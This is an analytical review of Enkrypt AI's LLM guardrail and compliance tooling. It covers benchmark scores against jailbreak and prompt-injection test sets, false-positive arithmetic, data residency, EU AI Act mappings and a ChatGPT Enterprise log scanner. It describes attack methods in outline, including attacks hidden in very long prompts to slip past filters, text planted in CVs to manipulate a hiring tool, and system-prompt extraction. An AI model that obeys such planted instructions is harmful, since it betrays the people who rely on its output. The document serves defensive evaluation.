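For coding agents, Enkrypt AI uses hooks, which are points where an agent such as Claude Code pauses to run outside software. Its hooks cover 11 kinds of event in Claude Code. The software scans prompts and tool inputs before the agent acts but monitors tool outputs afterwards, so it may record a leak in an output without preventing it. ClawPatrol, the plug-in for OpenClaw, works similarly, with six hooks and nine detectors.

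### Whether the data stays with the customer

Anaconda says that customers' data does not leave their environment and that prompts, customer data and model calls "stay inside your walls". But the sample code in the technical documentation sends text to Enkrypt AI's own internet address by default, and so does LiteLLM unless the customer changes a setting.

Only Enterprise customers can avoid sending their text to Enkrypt AI, by running the software in a private cloud or on their own servers. For the other plans, Enkrypt AI lists data retention of 7, 30 or 90 days, which implies that it receives those customers' data. The company says it doesn't train its models on customers' data, but customers on these plans still have to send it their text.

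The open-source gateway can run on a customer's own machines and still send text to Enkrypt AI for detection. Enkrypt AI advertises that no data leaves the environment when customers host the gateway themselves, but the same document describes this hybrid version, and the set-up steps in Enkrypt AI's *configuring guardrails* require a key for the company's service. ClawPatrol's file scanner also uses that service to assess suspicious changes. A buyer with strict data rules needs the detectors on its own servers too, and should have that written into the contract.

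### The company's own comparison

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur et al., 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on Enkrypt AI's guardrail. Five of the company's researchers, including both founders, published it in April 2025. It compares 22 configurations: five commercial services, five freely available filters, and twelve moderators built from general language models (four models, each under three sets of instructions).

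The researchers used five sets of attacks and five of harmless prompts. SAGE comes from Enkrypt AI's own prompt generator, and WildJailbreak is an outside collection of jailbreaks. "Long" hides attacks in very long prompts, because many filters check only the first part of a prompt. PHTest tests for false positives with harmless prompts that look harmful. The table shows Enkrypt AI's results next to those of Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Nvidia's open-source NeMo Guardrails, which ran with GPT-4o mini as its model.

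| Guardrail | SAGE | WildJailbreak | Long | PHTest | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI | 0.904 | 0.843 | 1.000 | 0.920 | About 0.05 |
| Azure | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.773 | 1.000 | About 0.07 |
| Bedrock | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.938 | About 0.20 |
| NeMo | 0.978 | 0.917 | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.69 to 1.02 |

The scores are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Recall is the share of real attacks that the guardrail flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks. The formula is

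F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score of 0.904 is easy to read as "90% caught", but that is wrong here. If SAGE contains only attacks, every flag is correct, precision is 1, and the formula rearranges to

recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

For Enkrypt AI that gives 0.904 ÷ 1.096, or about 82%, so the guardrail missed nearly one attack in five. The same calculation works for PHTest if all its prompts are harmless, because Kumar and colleagues used a weighted F1, which also counts the harmless class. Enkrypt AI's score of 0.920 then means it passed about 85% of the prompts and wrongly flagged about 15%.

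The paper implies, but doesn't state, that one set contains only attacks and the other only harmless prompts. Azure's scores of 0.010 and 1.000 support this assumption, since a filter that lets everything through would score 0 on the first set and 1 on the second. The conversion isn't safe for WildJailbreak or Long, whose mix of prompts is less clear, although a score of 1.000 means no errors on any mix.

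By the same measure, NeMo caught about 96% of the SAGE attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of PHTest, while Bedrock caught 86% and flagged 12%. Both were more accurate than Enkrypt AI on these two sets, and NeMo also did better on WildJailbreak. NeMo took more than ten times as long, but a small open-source filter from Vijil, another AI security company, beat Enkrypt AI on SAGE, WildJailbreak and a set of prompt injections at nearly the same speed. Vijil's filter did badly on long prompts, however, and flagged more of PHTest.

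No other commercial service matched Enkrypt AI's combination of fairly high scores on all ten test sets and a very short delay. On a popular collection of ready-made ChatGPT prompts, Enkrypt AI scored 0.993 and Bedrock scored only 0.112, which means Bedrock blocked about 94% of the prompts if all were harmless.

### How far to trust the comparison

Enkrypt AI's researchers built three of the five attack sets themselves: SAGE, Long and a collection of advanced jailbreaks. Long is the most suspect because it tests a feature the company was already selling. Two months earlier, Enkrypt AI's *Securing AI Systems* (2025) had advertised that the guardrail could read 14,000-character prompts while Azure stopped at 10,000. A perfect score on Long is encouraging for customers with long documents, but it is weak evidence of how the guardrail handles ordinary chat messages.

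There is no sign that the researchers rigged the results. Enkrypt AI lost to Bedrock on its own dataset, SAGE, but beat Bedrock and Azure on both outside attack sets.

Azure's score of 0.010 on SAGE is harder to accept, since it means the filter caught about one attack in 200. The researchers may have tested Azure's general content filter without Prompt Shield, Microsoft's separate check for jailbreaks and injections. They name only Azure Content Safety and give no settings. But the low score may also partly reflect a weak filter, since Kang and colleagues got similar results from Azure Content Safety on entirely different data. Either way, the score doesn't show how a carefully configured Azure system would perform.

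The description of the experiment has gaps as well. Kumar and colleagues describe the guardrails as filters on a model's answers, but their instructions to the language-model moderators concern users' requests. They also define a measure of how much a guardrail reduces usefulness, but report only F1 scores and delays.

The title claims more than the data support. Enkrypt AI's guardrail beat the one from Guardrails AI, another supplier, on all ten datasets and on speed, so a buyer who switched to Enkrypt AI's from Guardrails AI's would give up nothing that the study measured. This is a counterexample to the "no free lunch" hypothesis, which holds that reducing the risk of missed attacks always reduces usefulness or convenience.

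Making the same system stricter did raise both its catch rate and its false flags. With simple instructions, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash caught about 86% of SAGE and wrongly flagged 7% of PHTest. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, it caught 97% but wrongly flagged 30%, and it took about four times as long on the attacks. With more detailed instructions but no step-by-step reasoning, it caught 94% and wrongly flagged only 8%.

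Enkrypt AI's speed claims vary more than its accuracy claims. The time per check was about 70 milliseconds in the 2025 blog post, about 50 in the paper's measurements, and 29 in the gateway document. On its current product page, the company advertises under 15 milliseconds and calls the guardrails the "fastest" in the industry. The software may have improved, or the company may have measured shorter texts or left out network time. The difference hardly matters for most chatbots, because the model usually takes much longer to answer. Checks on images or audio are slower, at about 1.4 seconds.

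### Why false positives dominate in practice

A test set may be half attacks, but real traffic is almost all harmless, so a larger share of a guardrail's alarms will be false in real use than in testing. Suppose a company's chatbot receives one million requests, of which 0.1% are attacks. Its guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests.

| | Requests | Flagged | Passed |
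|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |

The guardrail raises 20,930 alarms, of which only 950 (about 4.5%) are real attacks. It misses another 50 attacks and blocks about 21 innocent users for every attack it stops.

These numbers are invented, but the 2% is realistic for Enkrypt AI. Its scores on three sets of ordinary prompts in the 2025 study imply that it wrongly flags 1% to 5% of them, if all are harmless. The 95% is higher than the 82% it achieved on SAGE.

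A false alarm does little harm if the application asks the user to rephrase, but it can do serious harm if it cuts off a patient who is describing symptoms. Enkrypt AI lets customers choose which detections block a request and which are only logged. A sensible buyer would start with logging alone, have staff read a sample of the flagged and unflagged messages, and then turn on blocking for one detector at a time.

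### "100% protected"

Enkrypt AI's own research contradicts the "100% protected" slogan on its home page. Its guardrail missed about 18% of the SAGE attacks, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that no configuration achieves the best safety, usefulness and convenience at once. The gateway document claims, without giving a source, that prompt injections get past language-model guardrails 86% of the time, and uses this figure to argue that customers also need control over tools. That argument is sound even if the figure is wrong.

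Enkrypt AI holds its rivals to a stricter standard. In July 2025 it announced a study of guardrails from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, based on 2,160 attempted attacks. According to Enkrypt AI (2025), the Azure and Meta systems let more than half of the attacks through, and none of the systems stopped every attack. Enkrypt AI's *When Guardrails Bend* shows that the company included Prompt Shield this time, so the earlier doubt about Azure's set-up matters less here.

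The study seems to have tested the products largely with their default settings, and the announcement promises advice on configuring them better. It gives no false-positive rates, so a filter that blocked every message, including harmless ones, would have ranked first. The study is a fair warning against relying on default settings. Enkrypt AI's own guardrail is not among the products named, and the study gives no reason to think it would have done better on the same attacks.

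### Outside benchmarks

Independent evidence on Enkrypt AI's guardrail is hard to find. The broadest recent benchmark, POLY-GUARD, tests 19 guardrails, including Azure's and Bedrock's, but not Enkrypt AI's. To build it, Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 real safety policies from eight fields, such as finance, law and education, and used language models to write over 100,000 examples that break or follow them. Each unsafe example has a safe counterpart on the same topic, so a guardrail can't succeed by reacting to keywords. Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, a competitor of Enkrypt AI whose product is also missing from the comparison.

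The results varied widely by field. Bedrock's F1 score ranged from 28 out of 100 on examples based on the EU AI Act to 80 on cybersecurity, and Azure's never rose above 21. Granite Guardian 3B, a small model from IBM, beat both in every category, with scores from 64 to 90. Most of the guardrails tested remained vulnerable to deliberate attempts at evasion, and they let harmful text through more often than they blocked harmless text.

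This variation makes it hard to infer Enkrypt AI's performance from its 2025 paper. The paper's attack sets consist mainly of general harms and jailbreaks, and a guardrail that does well on those may still do badly on a bank's rules about investment advice or a hospital's rules about patient records. Enkrypt AI's policy detector is meant to handle such rules, but the company did not include it in the comparison.

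## What the compliance tooling does and what it can prove

Enkrypt AI's compliance tools gather the results of its tests and guardrails and relate them to laws, standards and a company's own rules. A company might show the output to its lawyers before a launch, to an auditor, or to a customer who asks about AI risks. How much the output proves depends on the claim the company uses it to support.

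A framework mapping is a table that links test results or controls to the clauses of a law or standard. It doesn't show whether the results are good, and a company can have a mapping before it has tested anything. Enkrypt AI's *Build your AI policy in 5 minutes*, a free online form, generates a policy, a mapping and a set of guardrail rules from a few answers.

Evidence that a control works takes more effort, because someone has to try to break the control and record what happened.

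A conformity assessment is the legal procedure in which the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must show that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. For hiring tools and most other stand-alone uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Among stand-alone uses, outside assessors currently handle only biometric systems, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

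In certification, an outside body audits a company or product against a standard and issues a certificate. A certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, but it doesn't show that a particular chatbot obeys the law.

### From a PDF to an Evidence Pack

The process starts with the policy engine. Enkrypt AI's *Policy Atomizer* describes an older version that takes a PDF or pasted text and returns numbered rules, such as "The assistant's response must not promote violence or harm." Its replacement, the Policy Wizard, first uses the document to fill in a questionnaire about the agent's purpose, users, data access and prohibited actions. It then turns the answers into rules, each with a severity, a risk category and a link to a clause.

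These links need checking. In the sample output of Enkrypt AI's *Generate guardrail rules from the questionnaire (Policy Wizard API 2)*, a rule against individual investment advice is labeled "hipaa", the US law on health records. The label is probably a placeholder, but a real error of this kind would look the same in an auditor's spreadsheet, so the person who approves the control has to catch it. If they miss it, the customer can return to an earlier version in Enkrypt AI.

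Enkrypt AI's *Prove your AI controls are working* describes the "Evidence Pack", which collects the approved controls, the red-team results and the guardrails' log entries.

| Part of the pack | Contents |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | Main risks, open items and approval status |
| Control inventory | Each control's owner, scope, policy number and enforcement status |
| Coverage report | Which controls have been through red-teaming, which ones the guardrails enforce, and the gaps |
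| Runtime receipts | Decisions to allow, block, modify or escalate, each with a reason code and a trace number |
| Approval records | Who approved what, when, and under which version of the policy |
| Exception register | Risks the company has accepted, with a reason, an owner and a review date |

The coverage report and the exception register are the most useful parts for a sceptical reader, because they show what the company hasn't tested and which risks it has accepted. The receipts are easier to overrate, because a receipt proves that the guardrail made a decision, not that the decision was right. If the guardrail misses an attack, the log shows "allow", as it does for a harmless question.

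### The six frameworks

Enkrypt AI documents mappings to six frameworks, which differ a lot in kind.

| Framework | What it is | Controls in Enkrypt AI's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | A security community's list of risks | 10 |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | 10 |
| NIST AI RMF | Voluntary guidance from the US standards institute | 19 |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attacks on AI systems | 14 |
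| ISO/IEC 42001 | A standard for managing AI, open to certification | 9 |
| AIUC-1 | A private certification scheme | 6 |

Some of these "controls" are probably headings. The NIST framework has 19 categories divided into 72 subcategories, and the annex of ISO/IEC 42001 groups 38 controls under 9 headings. Enkrypt AI's totals match the 19 categories and the 9 headings. Six of the NIST categories cover governance, such as who in the company is responsible for AI risks, which a red-team prompt can't test.

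Anaconda's product page also lists SOC 2, but Enkrypt AI's documentation doesn't include it among the frameworks for red-team reports. A customer could upload the SOC 2 criteria as a PDF, but would have to check the resulting controls without a ready-made mapping.

A customer can convert any finished red-team run into a report on any of the six frameworks. This avoids the weaker attacks used in a run that starts from a framework. Enkrypt AI's *Get Compliance Report* shows that the report has fields for the controls, the attack success rate, the coverage and a count of the evidence, but none for a legal verdict.

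### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

A high-risk system under the Act is one used where it could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as in hiring, education or access to essential services. Its provider must have a quality management system, manage risks, govern the training data, write technical documentation, keep records, give users clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The NIST AI RMF is voluntary, although a customer may write it into a contract.

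Anaconda's description of the Act as "active August 2, 2026" is only partly right. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, transparency rules began to apply on that date, and authorities began to enforce them along with earlier rules on banned practices and general-purpose models. The law firm Reed Smith explains that the transparency rules cover synthetic content, deepfakes and AI that deals directly with people. The August 2026 date therefore matters to a bank with a customer chatbot.

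But lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which make up most of what a compliance product would help with. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, before Anaconda announced the purchase of Enkrypt AI, so the page was out of date from the start for buyers with high-risk systems.

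Anaconda could make a better legal case by citing a different date, 2 December 2026. Since then, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly generate such material with it and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The amending regulation lists guardrails and content filters as examples of safeguards, which must demonstrably reduce the risk. Attack tests on a filter are therefore directly relevant to whether a provider meets this duty.

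### What tests and logs can contribute

| Duty for high-risk systems | What attack tests and logs can add | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | How often jailbreaks and injections succeed | Tampering with the training data or the model |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | A log of guardrail decisions | Events that never pass through the guardrail |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Whether the system hands cases to a person | Whether that person can and does overrule it |
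| Data governance (Article 10) | A list of datasets, from the data risk audit | Whether the data suit the purpose and the people affected |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Approval records and a test history | Whether staff follow the company's procedures |

Enkrypt AI's evidence fits Article 15 best. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of that part of the Act, requires systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide from a German research institute, lists robustness test reports as one way to show compliance.

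Even on robustness, a test can't establish compliance, because the Act asks for an "appropriate" level and sets no maximum attack success rate. A provider with a rate of 4% can't tell from that figure whether it complies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. The same article of the Act also requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. An attack success rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a hiring tool could resist every attack and still rank honest applicants badly.

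### From a passed test to a duty met

The sales argument for the whole chain, from policy to Evidence Pack, can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The law imposes a duty.
2. A control captures the duty.
3. A test exercises the control.
4. The system passes the test.
5. Therefore the company has met the duty.

Suppose an employer in the EU uses a tool that scores job applicants. Red-teamers hide text such as "rank this candidate first" in 300 CVs, and none of the instructions works. The tool sends every rejection to a recruiter, who has ten seconds to confirm it, sees only a score and almost never changes the outcome.

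The first premise holds from 2 December 2027, because employment is one of the listed high-risk fields. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms this. Before that date, the employer must still obey discrimination and data protection law, but not these parts of the Act.

The argument fails at its second premise. A policy engine might turn the oversight duty into the rule "The assistant must refer every rejection to a person." The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that the people in charge be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and overrule or stop it. The rule omits these abilities, which make the referral worthwhile.

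The test has the same gap, because red-teamers can try to make the tool skip the referral but they don't test the recruiter. If all 300 independent attempts fail, the tool passes, and its true failure rate is probably below 1%. The conclusion is still false, because nobody is effectively reviewing the rejections.

The employer could test for this problem by slipping 50 deliberately wrong scores into the recruiter's queue and counting how many the recruiter corrects. A result of 5 out of 50 would reveal it. An attack generator can't run this test because it is an experiment on people and working conditions.

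The argument works much better for narrow duties about what a system outputs. If a chatbot must tell users that they are talking to a machine, a rule can capture nearly the whole duty and a test can check it directly. Enkrypt AI's older page *Achieve AI Compliance with a Single PDF Upload* has test prompts of this kind about race, marital status and national origin, under the US law against discrimination in lending. A reply that openly treats married applicants differently is strong evidence of a problem, but a set of replies with no such problem is weaker evidence that the system treats groups fairly across many decisions.

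### Evidence or proof

Enkrypt AI could answer that it supplies evidence and leaves legal judgments to others. The technical documentation supports this answer, since the compliance report contains only measurements. The Evidence Pack also allows for gaps and accepted risks, which would make little sense in a certificate.

The marketing claims more. Enkrypt AI calls the pack "proof that controls work" and promises to "Make AI compliance provable". Anaconda wrote of "verifiable compliance" when it announced the purchase. The older page advertised compliance from one PDF with "No work. Just results", which is wrong for any duty that involves staff. A buyer who read only these lines could easily believe that a good report settles the legal question.

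Gautam's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* is clearer about a similar mapping from the security company HackerOne, saying that it "does not guarantee compliance" and is not a regulatory certification. The post has a flaw too, since it still gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties.

### The 90% claim

Enkrypt AI and Anaconda both advertise a 90% saving, but they describe it differently. Enkrypt AI promised to cut "manual labor" on its older page and now refers to "manual compliance effort". Anaconda promises "90% Less time to certify and ship", then "90% faster", and further down "up to 90% faster". Neither company gives a method, baseline or customer count with the figure, and Anaconda doesn't name the certificate.

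These versions differ widely. Taking 90% less time would cut a 100-day project to 10 days, while working 90% faster, taken literally, would cut it to about 53. "Up to" could mean that one customer achieved the figure once. Reducing manual work may not shorten a project much if most of the time is spent waiting for an auditor.

Enkrypt AI also says that most teams finish their first Evidence Pack in under 30 days. Anaconda says on its page that certifying and shipping takes "weeks" without the product. If that means six weeks, a 90% reduction would leave about four days. Both claims could be true if only later releases go that quickly, but neither company says so. Until one of them publishes a baseline, a buyer would do better to base any business case on a timed pilot project than on the 90% figure.

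### The ChatGPT Enterprise integration

ChatGPT Enterprise is OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for organisations. A customer can't put a guardrail between its employees and ChatGPT, so Enkrypt AI reads the logs afterwards. According to Enkrypt AI's *OpenAI Compliance API Integration*, the customer gets a read-only key from OpenAI, chooses a period and picks from five detectors: injection, policy violation, personal data, toxicity and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. Enkrypt AI then downloads the logs, scans them and displays the findings on a dashboard.

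The scan covers ordinary chats, the coding agent Codex, custom agents, connected apps and a spreadsheet plug-in. It covers text in uploaded files but skips images. It doesn't cover applications that a company's developers build on OpenAI's models; those applications need a normal guardrail.

The scans do not block anything, so if an employee pastes a customer list into ChatGPT, the data have already reached OpenAI by the time a scan finds them. The event can take up to 30 minutes to appear in the logs. OpenAI deletes the log files after 30 days, so a company that scans only once a quarter would miss about two-thirds of each quarter.

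The integration can still help a company find out which rules its staff break and where they need training, because it checks messages against the company's own policy and reports the specific rule. Even the owner of the customer's account can't use the compliance functions without the role of governance officer. Enkrypt AI doesn't store the text of messages but fetches it from OpenAI when someone opens a finding. This helps privacy but makes audits harder, because an auditor who arrives months later may open a finding whose message no longer exists.

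The dashboard maps findings to five frameworks, including the EU AI Act, but a mapped finding is not necessarily a violation. An employee's abusive message may relate to the subject of an article without breaking it, and some findings will be false alarms.

Enkrypt AI's partnership isn't exclusive. OpenAI launched the interface with eight integrations from other suppliers, and the data security company Cyberhaven offers a connector that uses it too. Anaconda says a version for Anthropic's products is "coming soon".

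### Rival mappings

Several competitors also map findings automatically. Dreadnode's *Compliance* covers two OWASP lists, MITRE ATLAS, the NIST framework and Google's Secure AI Framework. Dreadnode explains its method more openly than Enkrypt AI does. The software gives every finding from a given type of attack the same fixed set of labels. An attempt to extract a system's hidden instructions, for example, gets OWASP's label for that risk and NIST's label "Measure". The labels therefore reflect what the tester tried, and no lawyer has examined the individual case.

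Dreadnode also displays the share of each framework's categories that a test covered. A system that failed every test could still show 100%, though the figure is easy to misread as a pass mark. The share also depends on the number of categories in the total. Dreadnode's example counts one OWASP category out of six as 17%, but the same page lists ten categories, which would make it 10%.

TrojAI, another AI security company, maps its results to OWASP, MITRE and NIST, according to Digital IT News' *TrojAI Expands Security With Agent-Led AI Red Teaming*. Like Enkrypt AI, it sells both testing and live protection. Converting documents into rules isn't unusual either. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* describes an Amazon Bedrock function that translates a document into formal logic, which is more precise than Enkrypt AI's plain-language rules.

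Enkrypt AI stands out for its single control number, which is meant to link a clause, the tests, the guardrail's decisions and the approval records. Its documented mappings include the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, which Dreadnode and TrojAI don't list. A buyer can check the link during a trial by picking a blocked request from the log and tracing it back to the clause, then doing the same for an attack that got through.
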